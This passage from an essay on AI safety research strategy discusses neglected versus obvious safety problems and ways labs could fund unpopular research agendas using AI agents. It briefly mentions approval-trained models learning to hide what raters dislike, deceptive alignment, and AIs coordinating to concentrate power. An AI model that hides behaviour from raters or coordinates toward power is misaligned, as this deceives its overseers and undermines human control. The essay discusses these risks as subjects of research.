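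In a reply to *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Wentworth worried less about false confidence than about solutions to obvious problems that make obscure ones worse. His example was training models on human approval, presumably because it can teach a model to hide what its raters would dislike. He was also suspicious of any argument that people shouldn't make a good change because others will respond badly to it. Dai answered that the usual argument against making AI more capable has a similar form, though Wentworth thought capabilities research was more directly dangerous.

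Another reply, which Dai attributes to Christiano, is that solving an obvious problem can be a necessary step toward solving an obscure one. A researcher who learns to align today's models may need those skills to align future ones. Dai accepts that this is possible but asks whether there are even more obscure problems that would be better to work on.

According to one commenter, many safety researchers also expect obscure problems to become obvious to leaders as AI improves. If so, it makes sense to have solutions ready rather than spend years persuading people. Deceptive alignment has become obvious in this way. Philosophical problems, such as how an AI should reason about ethics, are less likely to, because a more capable model wouldn't necessarily make mistakes about them visible.

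The most direct challenge is that leaders may overlook some problems because they don't matter. One commenter suspected that many neglected problems are neglected for good reason, and feared that Dai would draw scarce researchers into fruitless work. Dai had left examples out of the original post because readers might dismiss them as not real problems. Dai's later list includes the danger that AIs will coordinate so well that power becomes concentrated, and people's tendency to neglect risks while trying to do good. Both are easy enough to understand once stated. But a problem that only one person can recognize is hard to distinguish from a mistake, so Dai's advice to make such problems clearer is also the best way to find out which are real.

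Another reader listed four reasons why people overlook a problem. It may affect only future systems, depend on a long chain of unfamiliar ideas, conflict with a mistaken assumption, or be emotionally or politically inconvenient. Agents could build a demonstration on a small model with little effort, which might help with a problem that affects only future systems. They could also explain unfamiliar ideas more clearly. Neither would help much with a problem that leaders understand but would rather not face.

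### Ways to protect unpopular agendas

A lab could reserve a share of its agents' time for agendas its leaders don't favor. Two percent of 10,000 agents is 200. Running them around the clock at $22 an hour each would cost about $39 million a year, roughly a tenth of a percent of what Anthropic now spends on computing and infrastructure. The larger burden would again be the time people need to check the results.

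Somebody would also have to decide which unpopular agendas to support. Lab leaders would probably favor the ones closest to their own views. A lottery would avoid that but waste time on confused work. The studies of grant review suggest a compromise, in which experts remove the proposals that clearly make no sense and a lottery decides among the rest. Outsiders would also need to check that these agendas received their share, given what happened to OpenAI's promise of 20 percent.

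Outside review panels could help when a lab has a blind spot that outsiders don't share. Panel members would need access to confidential plans and enough time to understand each agenda, and the response to O'Brien and colleagues' survey suggests that qualified people are hard to recruit. Panels might also have the same bias against novelty. Averaging their scores would make this worse, because an agenda that two reviewers rate 5 and three rate 1 averages 2.6 and ranks below one that all five rate 3. A lab could instead support any agenda that one reviewer strongly favors, but almost every idea has a supporter somewhere, so the lab would have to accept some bad agendas.

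Another possibility is to give every agenda a small trial before rejecting it. Google DeepMind's interpretability team aims to find out within two weeks whether a direction is working, and drops it if it shows no promise. The team accepts that some research needs longer, and some of its members disagree about how much to favor quick results. Agents make such trials cheap, since ten of them working around the clock for two weeks would cost about $74,000.

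Short trials will reject some good agendas that are slow to show results. If a worthwhile theoretical agenda has a 10 percent chance of showing anything useful in two weeks, a two-week trial will wrongly reject it nine times out of ten. A longer trial helps only if it measures the right thing. Google DeepMind's team says that in the first six months after an influential early result, it learned little about whether sparse autoencoders would achieve their main purpose, because reconstruction error doesn't measure that. Before a trial begins, a lab could write down which result would change its mind, then publish that along with any rejection. Outside researchers would then know what result could get the agenda reconsidered.
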